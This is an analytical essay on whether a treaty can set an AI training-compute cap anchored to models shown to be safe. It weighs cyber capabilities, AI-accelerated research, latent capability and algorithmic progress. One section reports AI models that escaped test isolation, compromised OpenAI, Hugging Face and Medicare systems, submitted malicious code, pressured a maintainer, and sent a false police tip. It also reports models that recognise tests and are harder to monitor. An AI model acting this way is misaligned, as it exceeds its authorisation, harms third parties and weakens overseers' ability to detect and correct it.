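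A specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of which were new. This was more than five times the number from a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI offers the model only to approved security customers, and Google and Anthropic run similar schemes for vetted users.

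Claude Mythos had shown related abilities earlier. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of an attack on a practice network built by the British government's AI Security Institute, which it did in at least one of ten attempts. Anthropic's account mentions a simulated attack on a corporate network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours.

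Whether this counts as a catastrophic capability depends partly on how catastrophe is defined. The Linux exploits require an attacker who already has ordinary access to the machine, and developers can use the same findings to repair the software. But California's law sets its threshold at $1 billion of damage, and the White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack did about $10 billion, with far less sophisticated help. A model that meets OpenAI's definition of Critical could very plausibly enable an attack on that scale if someone used it without safeguards.

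In late 2026, AI developers also reported weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. Google DeepMind's agents, guided by human experts, found two weaknesses within weeks in an old form of RSA encryption that uses 1024-bit keys, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). Standards bodies had advised against keys that short for more than a decade. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic published a *Joint statement* on their own cryptographic findings. They said the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government about them and restricted access to the results, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

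With the details secret, outsiders can't judge how serious these findings are or match them to a training run of known size.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is plausibly the cause. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current ones.

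METR had published its own assessment five days earlier. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up, but the reasons it gives are redacted.

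Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why doubling overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Capability grows through better methods as well as more compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model in which the two matter equally:

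rate of discovery ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The estimate is sensitive to the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, and staff are poor judges of their own productivity. But even a result half as large would be a major change in how AI research works.

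Anthropic's earlier reports had been more reassuring. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

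The best evidence on the other side comes from the same review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agree that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, even though they think it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

This capability is hard for an anchored cap to address because no single training run produces it. The acceleration comes from many copies of several models working with a large staff and huge data centres. The same models in a small country's laboratory would speed up research much less. A cap at the size of Anthropic's current models would allow the acceleration to continue, because it produces better methods rather than larger training runs.

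### The incidents and the harm they did

Models have also acted outside the limits their developers set. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, but nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and Astra's test results as reasons for stronger safeguards. Astra was not involved, so the models responsible were apparently ones OpenAI had rated below Critical or had not yet rated.

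By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

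In a July test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The test ran with internet access and without cyber safeguards. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the institute found no resulting harm. When researchers replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

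Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its own model, Claude, had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. The police objected most to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident.

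None of these incidents came near a catastrophe, and several happened only because testers had removed safeguards. But as in a serious loss of control, the model crossed a boundary, and the people responsible often learned of it late. Neither the developers nor the victims could count on noticing a worse incident in time.

Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so a cap at the size of the largest runs would not have prevented the false tip. Conduct can also improve as models advance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI also reported that Astra is substantially harder for people to monitor by reading its written reasoning. A treaty that relied on compute alone would miss most of this, because training methods seem to affect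 conduct at least as much as size does.

### What each meaning of "safe" selects

If "observed to be safe" means only that no catastrophe has happened, C is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP on the public record, and 10^27 or more if Greenblatt is right about Mythos. Unreleased models might raise it further, but negotiators could reasonably exclude any that only a company's staff have used, since those have had little chance to cause a catastrophe.

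If "safe" means that testers looked for catastrophic capabilities and found none, Astra doesn't count as safe, because OpenAI's tests found one. Mythos probably doesn't either, given its cyber results and Anthropic's restrictions on who may use it. The leading models since mid-2025 are at best doubtful on biology, so the search for C has to go back to models from early 2025.

The answer also depends on how severe a capability must be to disqualify a model. If negotiators disqualified only models that reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass, since OpenAI rated it at the lower level of High. But negotiators couldn't set the cap at its training compute until OpenAI disclosed that figure.

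If "safe" means that the developer has contained a dangerous model, Astra and Fable qualify, because their developers sell them to the public behind safeguards. This definition again gives no number for the cap, because neither company has published the size of its training run. It also relies on the developers' record of containment, which is their least convincing. Their public safeguards have so far prevented any known catastrophe, but the isolation of their test environments failed repeatedly within a few months. A training cap governs the period before release, when models are in those test environments.

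### Three possible levels

Negotiators who want a numerical cap have three realistic levels to choose from. The costs below all assume the same price per operation as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

| Level | Training compute (FLOP) | Approximate cost | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known run (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^26 | $490 million | No catastrophe |
| Largest run whose developer ruled out severe capabilities (GPT-4.5) | 6.4 × 10^25 | $63 million | OpenAI's tests of early 2025 |
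| Largest open model of 2024–2025 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 3.8 × 10^25 | $37 million | Over two years of use outside its developer's control |

A cap at Grok 4's level would disrupt the industry least. It would probably also let any member state train something like the best models of 2026, without the filters and vetting that OpenAI and Anthropic apply. xAI published no safety assessment when it released Grok 3 or Grok 4, so the cap would be based on a model that had less public scrutiny at its release than several smaller ones.

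The case for counting GPT-4.5 as safe is stronger. In its February 2025 system card, OpenAI rated the model "medium" for biological and chemical weapons, meaning that it might help experts reproduce known threats but would not enable people with only basic training to do so. It rated the model "low" for cyberattack and for acting autonomously. However, OpenAI was rating its own product, and the tests are now almost two years old. Epoch AI also classes its estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute as low-precision.

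Claude Opus 4 poses another problem. Epoch AI guesses that it took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 likely. At the low end, Opus 4 would have used less compute than GPT-4.5. Because the argument for an anchored cap requires every run up to C to be safe, one model of doubtful safety at 5 × 10^25 FLOP would bring the cap below that figure, regardless of what OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5 showed. A drafter could avoid this by treating doubtful models as safe, but the cap would then no longer require that models be shown to be safe.

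That leaves the scale of the open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Epoch AI found that most large open models had taken between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, far less than the biggest proprietary ones. Llama 3.1 405B is near the top of the scale for open models, and there is little doubt about its compute. Any government can download it, remove its safeguards and run its own tests. Meta cannot withdraw the copies or filter what people ask them, so the model's record since July 2024 covers use without safeguards, unlike the records of Astra and Fable. But running the model requires an expensive server, so fewer people have tried to misuse it than its downloads suggest.

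The open-model level is the most defensible cap given the evidence about existing models. It is about thirteen times smaller than the largest known run, so it would forbid runs of a size that companies have already completed without disaster. Even this level may not meet the argument's own standard, because some of the Claude models of 2026 whose safety is in doubt took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP and might turn out to be smaller than Llama.

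### Two readings of the record

The case for still counting these models as safe starts with the results of very wide use. OpenAI has given paying customers a model that it rates Critical for cyberattack, and no known catastrophe has followed in three months. The incidents of 2026 caused minor damage. Companies noticed dangerous abilities before release, slowed down and added protections, and METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low. On this reading, the companies' warnings mainly show that their testing works.

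In early 2025 OpenAI could still rate its largest model below the level of serious concern. By late 2026 it had confirmed a severe cyber capability, its models had neared the top biology level, and Anthropic expected AI to double its rate of progress. On the more worrying reading, safeguards, vetting and perhaps luck have prevented a catastrophe, and a treaty cannot extend any of these to other developers by capping training compute.

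Both readings fit the facts because they concern different questions. The reassuring one is about whether these companies, with these safeguards, have so far kept dangerous models from doing great harm. The worrying one is the better guide for a training cap, which has to account for what the next model could do, whoever trains it. Governments that still preferred a cap at Grok 4's level would also need binding rules on safeguards and inspectors to enforce them.

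## Abilities a model has but has not yet shown

Even a cap at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B assumes that people know what a model of that size can do. In fact they know only what it has done so far. A trained model can have latent capability, which means an ability that it already has, or that someone could give it cheaply, but that it has not yet shown. Such an ability can appear long after the training run, in any of these ways:

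- Elicitation: the model could do the task all along, but testers did not find the prompt, the tools or the number of attempts that would have revealed it.
- Post-training: someone trains the model a little further and gives it an ability it lacked.
- Use: someone connects the model to tools, runs many copies as a team or lets it compute for longer.

Only post-training uses any training compute, so a training cap cannot limit what people achieve through better elicitation or heavier use.

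### What testers fail to elicit

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When the original model was given 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, and about 24% of single attempts succeeded. A tester who checked only the original model's most likely answer would have recorded 29 failures.

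The answers to such problems are short numbers, so a few of those successes may have been lucky guesses. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among 64, which is much easier for a cyberattack than for laboratory work.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one testing setup unless it describes how the testers drew those capabilities out. It cites Apollo Research, a testing organisation, which observed that models that fail without tools or supporting software often succeed with them. Developers know about this problem but tend to be vague about how they address it. One developer's safety framework promised to test models with the tools an attacker might use, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it only 25% for explaining how it allows for later enhancements.

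### What post-training adds

Further training can greatly change a pretrained model's abilities. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps. This training took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the underlying model.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only brings out those a model already has from pretraining. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that in mathematics it mostly refines reasoning patterns the model learned in pretraining, and observed no new patterns. The experiment with the 29 problems suggests the same. But when the same researchers trained a model for 2,000 more steps, its accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which they consider a modest but real gain in reasoning.

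If the ability is already there, testers could in principle find it by sampling the original model often enough, but in practice this may be impossible for long tasks. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The model arguably has the ability, but it will complete the whole attack only about once in a million attempts, too rarely for ordinary tests to detect. If reinforcement learning then raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the attack 36% of the time.

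Pretraining still limits what post-training can achieve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to play chess so that they could control both stages. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, a model's pretraining loss predicted its final performance well. Models with longer pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and the researchers saw the same pattern in a mathematics model with a billion parameters. These results favor a cap because they suggest that limiting pretraining also limits latent capability. But the models were small, and the prediction assumes a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, whereas a developer can keep adding more.

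### What users can unlock

A user can often get better results from the same model by paying for more computation. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when allowed at least 10 million tokens per task, and some tasks took as many as 50 million. With a lower token limit, the testers would have concluded that the models could not do these tasks.

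AISI saw the same effect in longer attacks on two practice networks, one built like a company's and the other like an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, an attempt using 100 million tokens would cost $500, which many criminals could afford.

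Newer models also did better on the same token budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the company network attack, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8. So a larger budget adds to the effect of a better model.

Tools and supporting software can add abilities in the same way. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's model a far better programmer, without extra training, by giving it access to a programmer's files and tools. A test of the model alone in 2024 could not have covered software that did not yet exist.

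### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare such improvements with the effect of a larger training run, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They call it the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the training compute of the model that received the enhancement, and C′ is the training compute a model without it would need to do equally well. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP gets a web browser and then matches an unaided model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the browser's gain is 5.

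Davidson and colleagues calculated the gain for enhancements other researchers had already published. Most gains were above 5 and many were above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

| Enhancement | Gain on the tasks tested | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
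| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Having a second model choose the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Running copies of the model as an agent that plans and learns from mistakes | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |

These numbers are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and many of the figures are lower bounds. Most enhancements help with only some tasks, so a gain of 20 in arithmetic does not make a model generally equivalent to one 20 times larger. Nobody knew how far the gains would add up when people combined enhancements, or how they would change as models grew. Some enhancements worked only on sufficiently large models, which suggests that larger models may have more latent capability.

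The reasoning models that arrived in late 2024 allowed a more relevant measurement. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built from. Epoch AI used the scores of earlier GPT models to estimate how much pretraining compute would normally be needed to match o1. On a set of PhD-level science questions, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to about 9 times as much pretraining compute. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10 times, and individual results ranged from 1 to 100 times. Training the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute than training the models they came from.

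Epoch AI estimated from versions of Claude that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. The two effects multiply, so in a tenfold gain each would account for a little over threefold. The estimate depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from, and the curve ignores other improvements in training methods.

About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the model's answers and provide feedback during training. A computer can also check whether a cyberattack succeeded, but it can't check most laboratory work, so post-training that uses little compute is likely to bring out dangerous cyber abilities sooner than biological ones.

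A tenfold gain is large compared with the differences between the proposed caps. Grok 4 took about thirteen times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. If reasoning training gave a model with Llama's compute a tenfold gain, the central estimate, it would do about as well on the affected tasks as an ordinary model trained with nearly as much compute as Grok 4.

### GPT-4o, o1 and o3

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, presented evidence that post-training can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan was responding to a proposal to pace AI development by limiting that loss, but the evidence also matters for a compute cap. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one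 scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o3 finished 22 points ahead of GPT-4o on Epoch AI's measure. The best models without reasoning training have been gaining about 6 points a year, so they would have taken between three and four years to gain 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show a smaller gain, with three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 despite having nearly the same loss.

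Epoch AI's public index scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. Anthropic's score for o1 is close to Epoch's, and its score for o3 is slightly higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement must also come from longer thinking, which reinforcement learning taught the models to use well.

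Equal loss does not prove equal training compute, and OpenAI has not published the compute for any of these models. But Epoch AI thinks o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. It also calculates that adding the same amount of compute to pretraining would have barely changed the scores. o3's base model is less certain and may have been the later GPT-4.1.

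Testers judge a model with the post-training, tools and computing budget it has on a particular date. All of these change while the number of operations in the original training run stays the same. If testers had examined GPT-4o thoroughly when it came out in May 2024 and found it harmless, they could have been right about that model and still have known little about what OpenAI would make from it within a year. The argument for an anchored cap depends on the assumption that observers need to judge each completed run only once.

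OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 by putting more post-training into a smaller model, so a cap at GPT-4.5's training compute would have allowed it. OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 "medium" for biological and chemical weapons, but as a precaution it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High". If doubtful models do not count as safe, the cap would therefore have to be lower than GPT-4.5's training compute, even if the tests of GPT-4.5 were reliable.

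### Limiting what people add later

Governments could start by counting all post-training towards the cap, as California's law does for its reporting threshold. This would have had little effect on o1, because its post-training was small, but it matters more as post-training grows. If reinforcement learning uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining amount, and another tenfold increase raises it to 11 times. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the model's reinforcement learning had used as much compute as its pretraining, so a developer near the cap could not have kept making tenfold increases for long.

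A cap that left out post-training would also push developers to rely on it more. Kaplan considers this dangerous because reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue goals that its developer did not intend. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments. Evidence suggests that faulty environments contributed to some of its models' recent misbehaviour.

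Even if the cap counts all training compute, including post-training, a developer can still train a smaller base model and use the compute saved for post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The total stays under the cap, but no earlier run with that split has shown whether the resulting model is safe.

MIRI's draft treaty separately limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, about 0.26% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If the percentages that Davidson and colleagues found hold at this scale, developers could still teach that model to use tools (0.1%) or train a second model to choose among its answers (0.05%). The limit would rule out reasoning training on the scale of R1-Zero's, which used about a fifth of the compute that MIRI estimates for its base model, DeepSeek-V3. That is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the limit.

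So the rule targets the right kind of training, but governments would struggle to enforce it. A hundred H100 chips working at 40% of full speed could perform 10^23 operations in about a month, and inspectors could easily overlook a site that small. The treaty would also have to count training by successive owners toward the same limit. Otherwise one group could use its full allowance and pass the model to another group to train further.

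Better testing would reduce the problem at its source. Testers could fine-tune the model themselves, give it the best tools available and allow budgets as large as a serious attacker's. Each enhancement that they try is one less surprise later. For those that nobody has invented yet, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means taking precautions before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. A cap could include such a buffer by dividing the largest safe run by the gain that people might still achieve:

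buffered cap = C / later gain

If later enhancements improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 10, a cap anchored to Llama 3.1 405B falls from 3.8 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the gain is 100, the cap falls to 3.8 × 10^23. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 is between these two, so latent capability gives it some support it otherwise lacks. But Epoch AI's range of 1 to 100 would justify a cap anywhere from 3.8 × 10^25 down to 3.8 × 10^23, and reasoning training is only one enhancement. Negotiators would have to agree on the gain as well as on which run was safe.

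The remaining option is to keep a model's weights, its trained parameters, from spreading. While a company holds them, outsiders can use the model only through its service, so the company can decide who may fine-tune the model, what tools it may use and how long it may run. The company can also retest the model when someone publishes a new technique and withdraw it if the results are bad, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

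Latent abilities make it harder to choose which model to use as the anchor for the cap. Llama 3.1 405B's safety record is so useful because the model is publicly available, but that also lets anyone keep improving it. Still, many independent groups have had more than two years to fine-tune it, so outsiders have probably explored its latent abilities better than those of any secret model of the same size.

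### Whether the world already carries the risk

A defender of the anchored cap can accept that existing models have unknown abilities and still argue that this is no reason for a lower cap, because those models exist whatever limit the treaty sets. If someone will eventually find a way to make a model of size C dangerous, companies have already trained models that carry that danger. Allowing more models of the same size would then add little danger, and forbidding them would give up useful AI for almost no gain in safety.

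Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then probably build even smarter AI. If so, a lower cap on new runs would not reduce this danger, and governments would need rules on the post-training and use of existing models whichever cap they chose.

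The defender's reply is strongest for models with public weights. Thousands of people may hold copies of Llama, and one more model with the same abilities would hardly change what an attacker could obtain. The reply is much weaker for the largest models, because only a few companies hold those. Suppose that each holder has a 1% chance per year of misusing its model or losing it to someone who will. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 3% with three holders and 26% with 30. A cap at the size of the largest runs allows the number of holders to grow like this, and the new holders might have weaker security than the first three. If even one of them published its weights, anyone could obtain the model, and a few companies could no longer manage the risk.

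A new model of size C may also have more latent capability than an old one. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If the pattern that Shen and colleagues found in small models holds for large ones, models with lower loss will gain more from the same reinforcement learning. Better training methods could therefore increase latent capability under a fixed cap, adding risk that existing models do not already carry.

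The reply that the world already carries the risk also changes the justification for the cap. An anchored cap was supposed to rest on evidence that models of a certain size are safe. This reply needs no such evidence, and it would support a cap at the largest existing run equally well if that run's model were known to be dangerous.

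## How better algorithms raise capability under a fixed cap

Developers also get more out of new training runs by choosing better text, changing the network's design and judging the model's size more accurately. The same number of operations therefore produces a stronger model than it did a year earlier. A cap fixed in FLOP does not adjust for these gains, and the tests used to set it covered only models built with the methods of the time.

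### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a run at the cap C, carried out t years after the reference date, has an effective compute of:

E(t) = C × g^t

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve left, so developers need less compute to reach any given capability. A developer who kept the old method would have to multiply their compute by the size of that shift to do equally well.

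Suppose testers find in year 0 that a model trained with C operations is safe. A year later, a run of the same size has an effective compute of g × C, which is unlike anything tested in year 0. Extrapolation seemed fairly reliable for an increase of 10% above C. But under a fixed cap, effective compute rises by that much in about a month if g is 3, and in under three weeks if g is 6.

To keep new models within the range that the testers examined, governments would have to lower the cap each year:

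cap after t years = C / g^t

The table applies both formulas to a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly gain (g) | Years until effective compute is ten times C | Effective compute after two years | Cap that holds capability constant after two years | The same after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
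| 10 | 1.0 | 10^28 | 10^24 | 10^21 |

Better algorithms change what the evidence from Llama 3.1 405B can support, since the model is almost two and a half years old. If g, the yearly factor by which algorithms become more efficient, is 3, a run of Llama's size (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) with today's methods would match a run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 2024 methods, which is the estimated size of the Grok 4 run. If g is 6, the matching run would be about five times larger. Holding new models to Llama's level would now take a cap between 5 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a range that includes MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24.

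### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) recounts that the study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round up to 3. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. Earlier work on image recognition had found a similar halving time of nine months.

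Those data end in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on its capabilities index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning. Some of that acceleration may come from larger training runs, but the estimate could well be too low for the years since 2023.

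Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of 6. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then described each model's capability as:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. The average over three Llama families was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of:

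g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give values of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, a result that Ho and colleagues regard with some suspicion. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms and data instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

For a fixed cap, the yearly rise in b is more useful than g because it measures how much more capable models trained at the cap become. It is also less uncertain, with central estimates between 0.26 and 0.40 for the three families. GPT-5 scores 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5. At the average yearly rise in b, developers could make an improvement of that size in about two years without using more compute. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 a year overall, so a fixed cap would have removed a little under half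 the progress, assuming research continued as before.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) divides up the growth in a similar way. Each year, hardware improves by a factor of 1.5, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 3, for a combined factor of about 11. A cap stops better hardware and higher spending from making the largest runs any larger, but it doesn't limit gains in algorithmic efficiency.

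Estimates are higher still for catching up, which means reproducing a capability that another model has already shown. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Developers who are catching up know the capability is achievable, and they can often copy published methods or train on a larger model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example of training on a larger model's answers, kept 97% of that model's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train.

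These faster rates are the right ones for judging how soon a hidden project could copy a known dangerous model. They are less relevant to the strongest model a cap would permit, since its developer would have no stronger model to copy. But if the treaty sets the cap below the frontier and leaves larger old models in use, developers can train new models to imitate the old ones.

All of these numbers are very uncertain. With error bars, the estimates that Ho collected for Epoch AI range from 1.1 to 300 a year. Researchers know the training compute of too few models, and benchmarks rarely stay useful long enough to show a trend. One common method is to fit a line through the most efficient models at a given capability, sometimes with so few points that it has produced a rate of 30,000 a year. Statistical models avoid this problem but require assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that every company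 had equally good methods at any time, and Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

A direct comparison still suggests a several-fold gain each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but did far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI converts that improvement to a 2- to 5-fold gain a year. Ho's best guess, which also counts post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Training models to do well on benchmarks inflates such estimates, while most published estimates leave out much of the gain from post-training.

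### Caps frozen in 2023 and 2025

Suppose governments had frozen the cap in March 2023 at GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The treaty would have blocked Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. It would have allowed DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24. Epoch AI observes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, o1 is 0.68 above GPT-4, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Less than two years after the freeze, a company could have legally trained a model far better than GPT-4 with about a fifth of the permitted compute.

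OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, so it would also have been legal under the cap. OpenAI said the model nearly matched the company's o4-mini on core reasoning tests, and o4-mini scores only 0.18 below GPT-5. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and the DeepSeek models.

DeepSeek-V3 also provides a rough check on g. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, was stronger, and took a seventh of the compute to train, which implies a gain of at least a factor of 3 a year. This compares only two models from different companies, so it can't establish the value of g, but it makes a very low g hard to believe.

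The comparison somewhat overstates how badly a real freeze would have failed. Under the treaty, nobody would have trained the larger models whose answers and published methods helped later developers. OpenAI may also have used a larger model to produce training data for gpt-oss-120b. Under a cap, some of the later models might have been weaker or arrived later.

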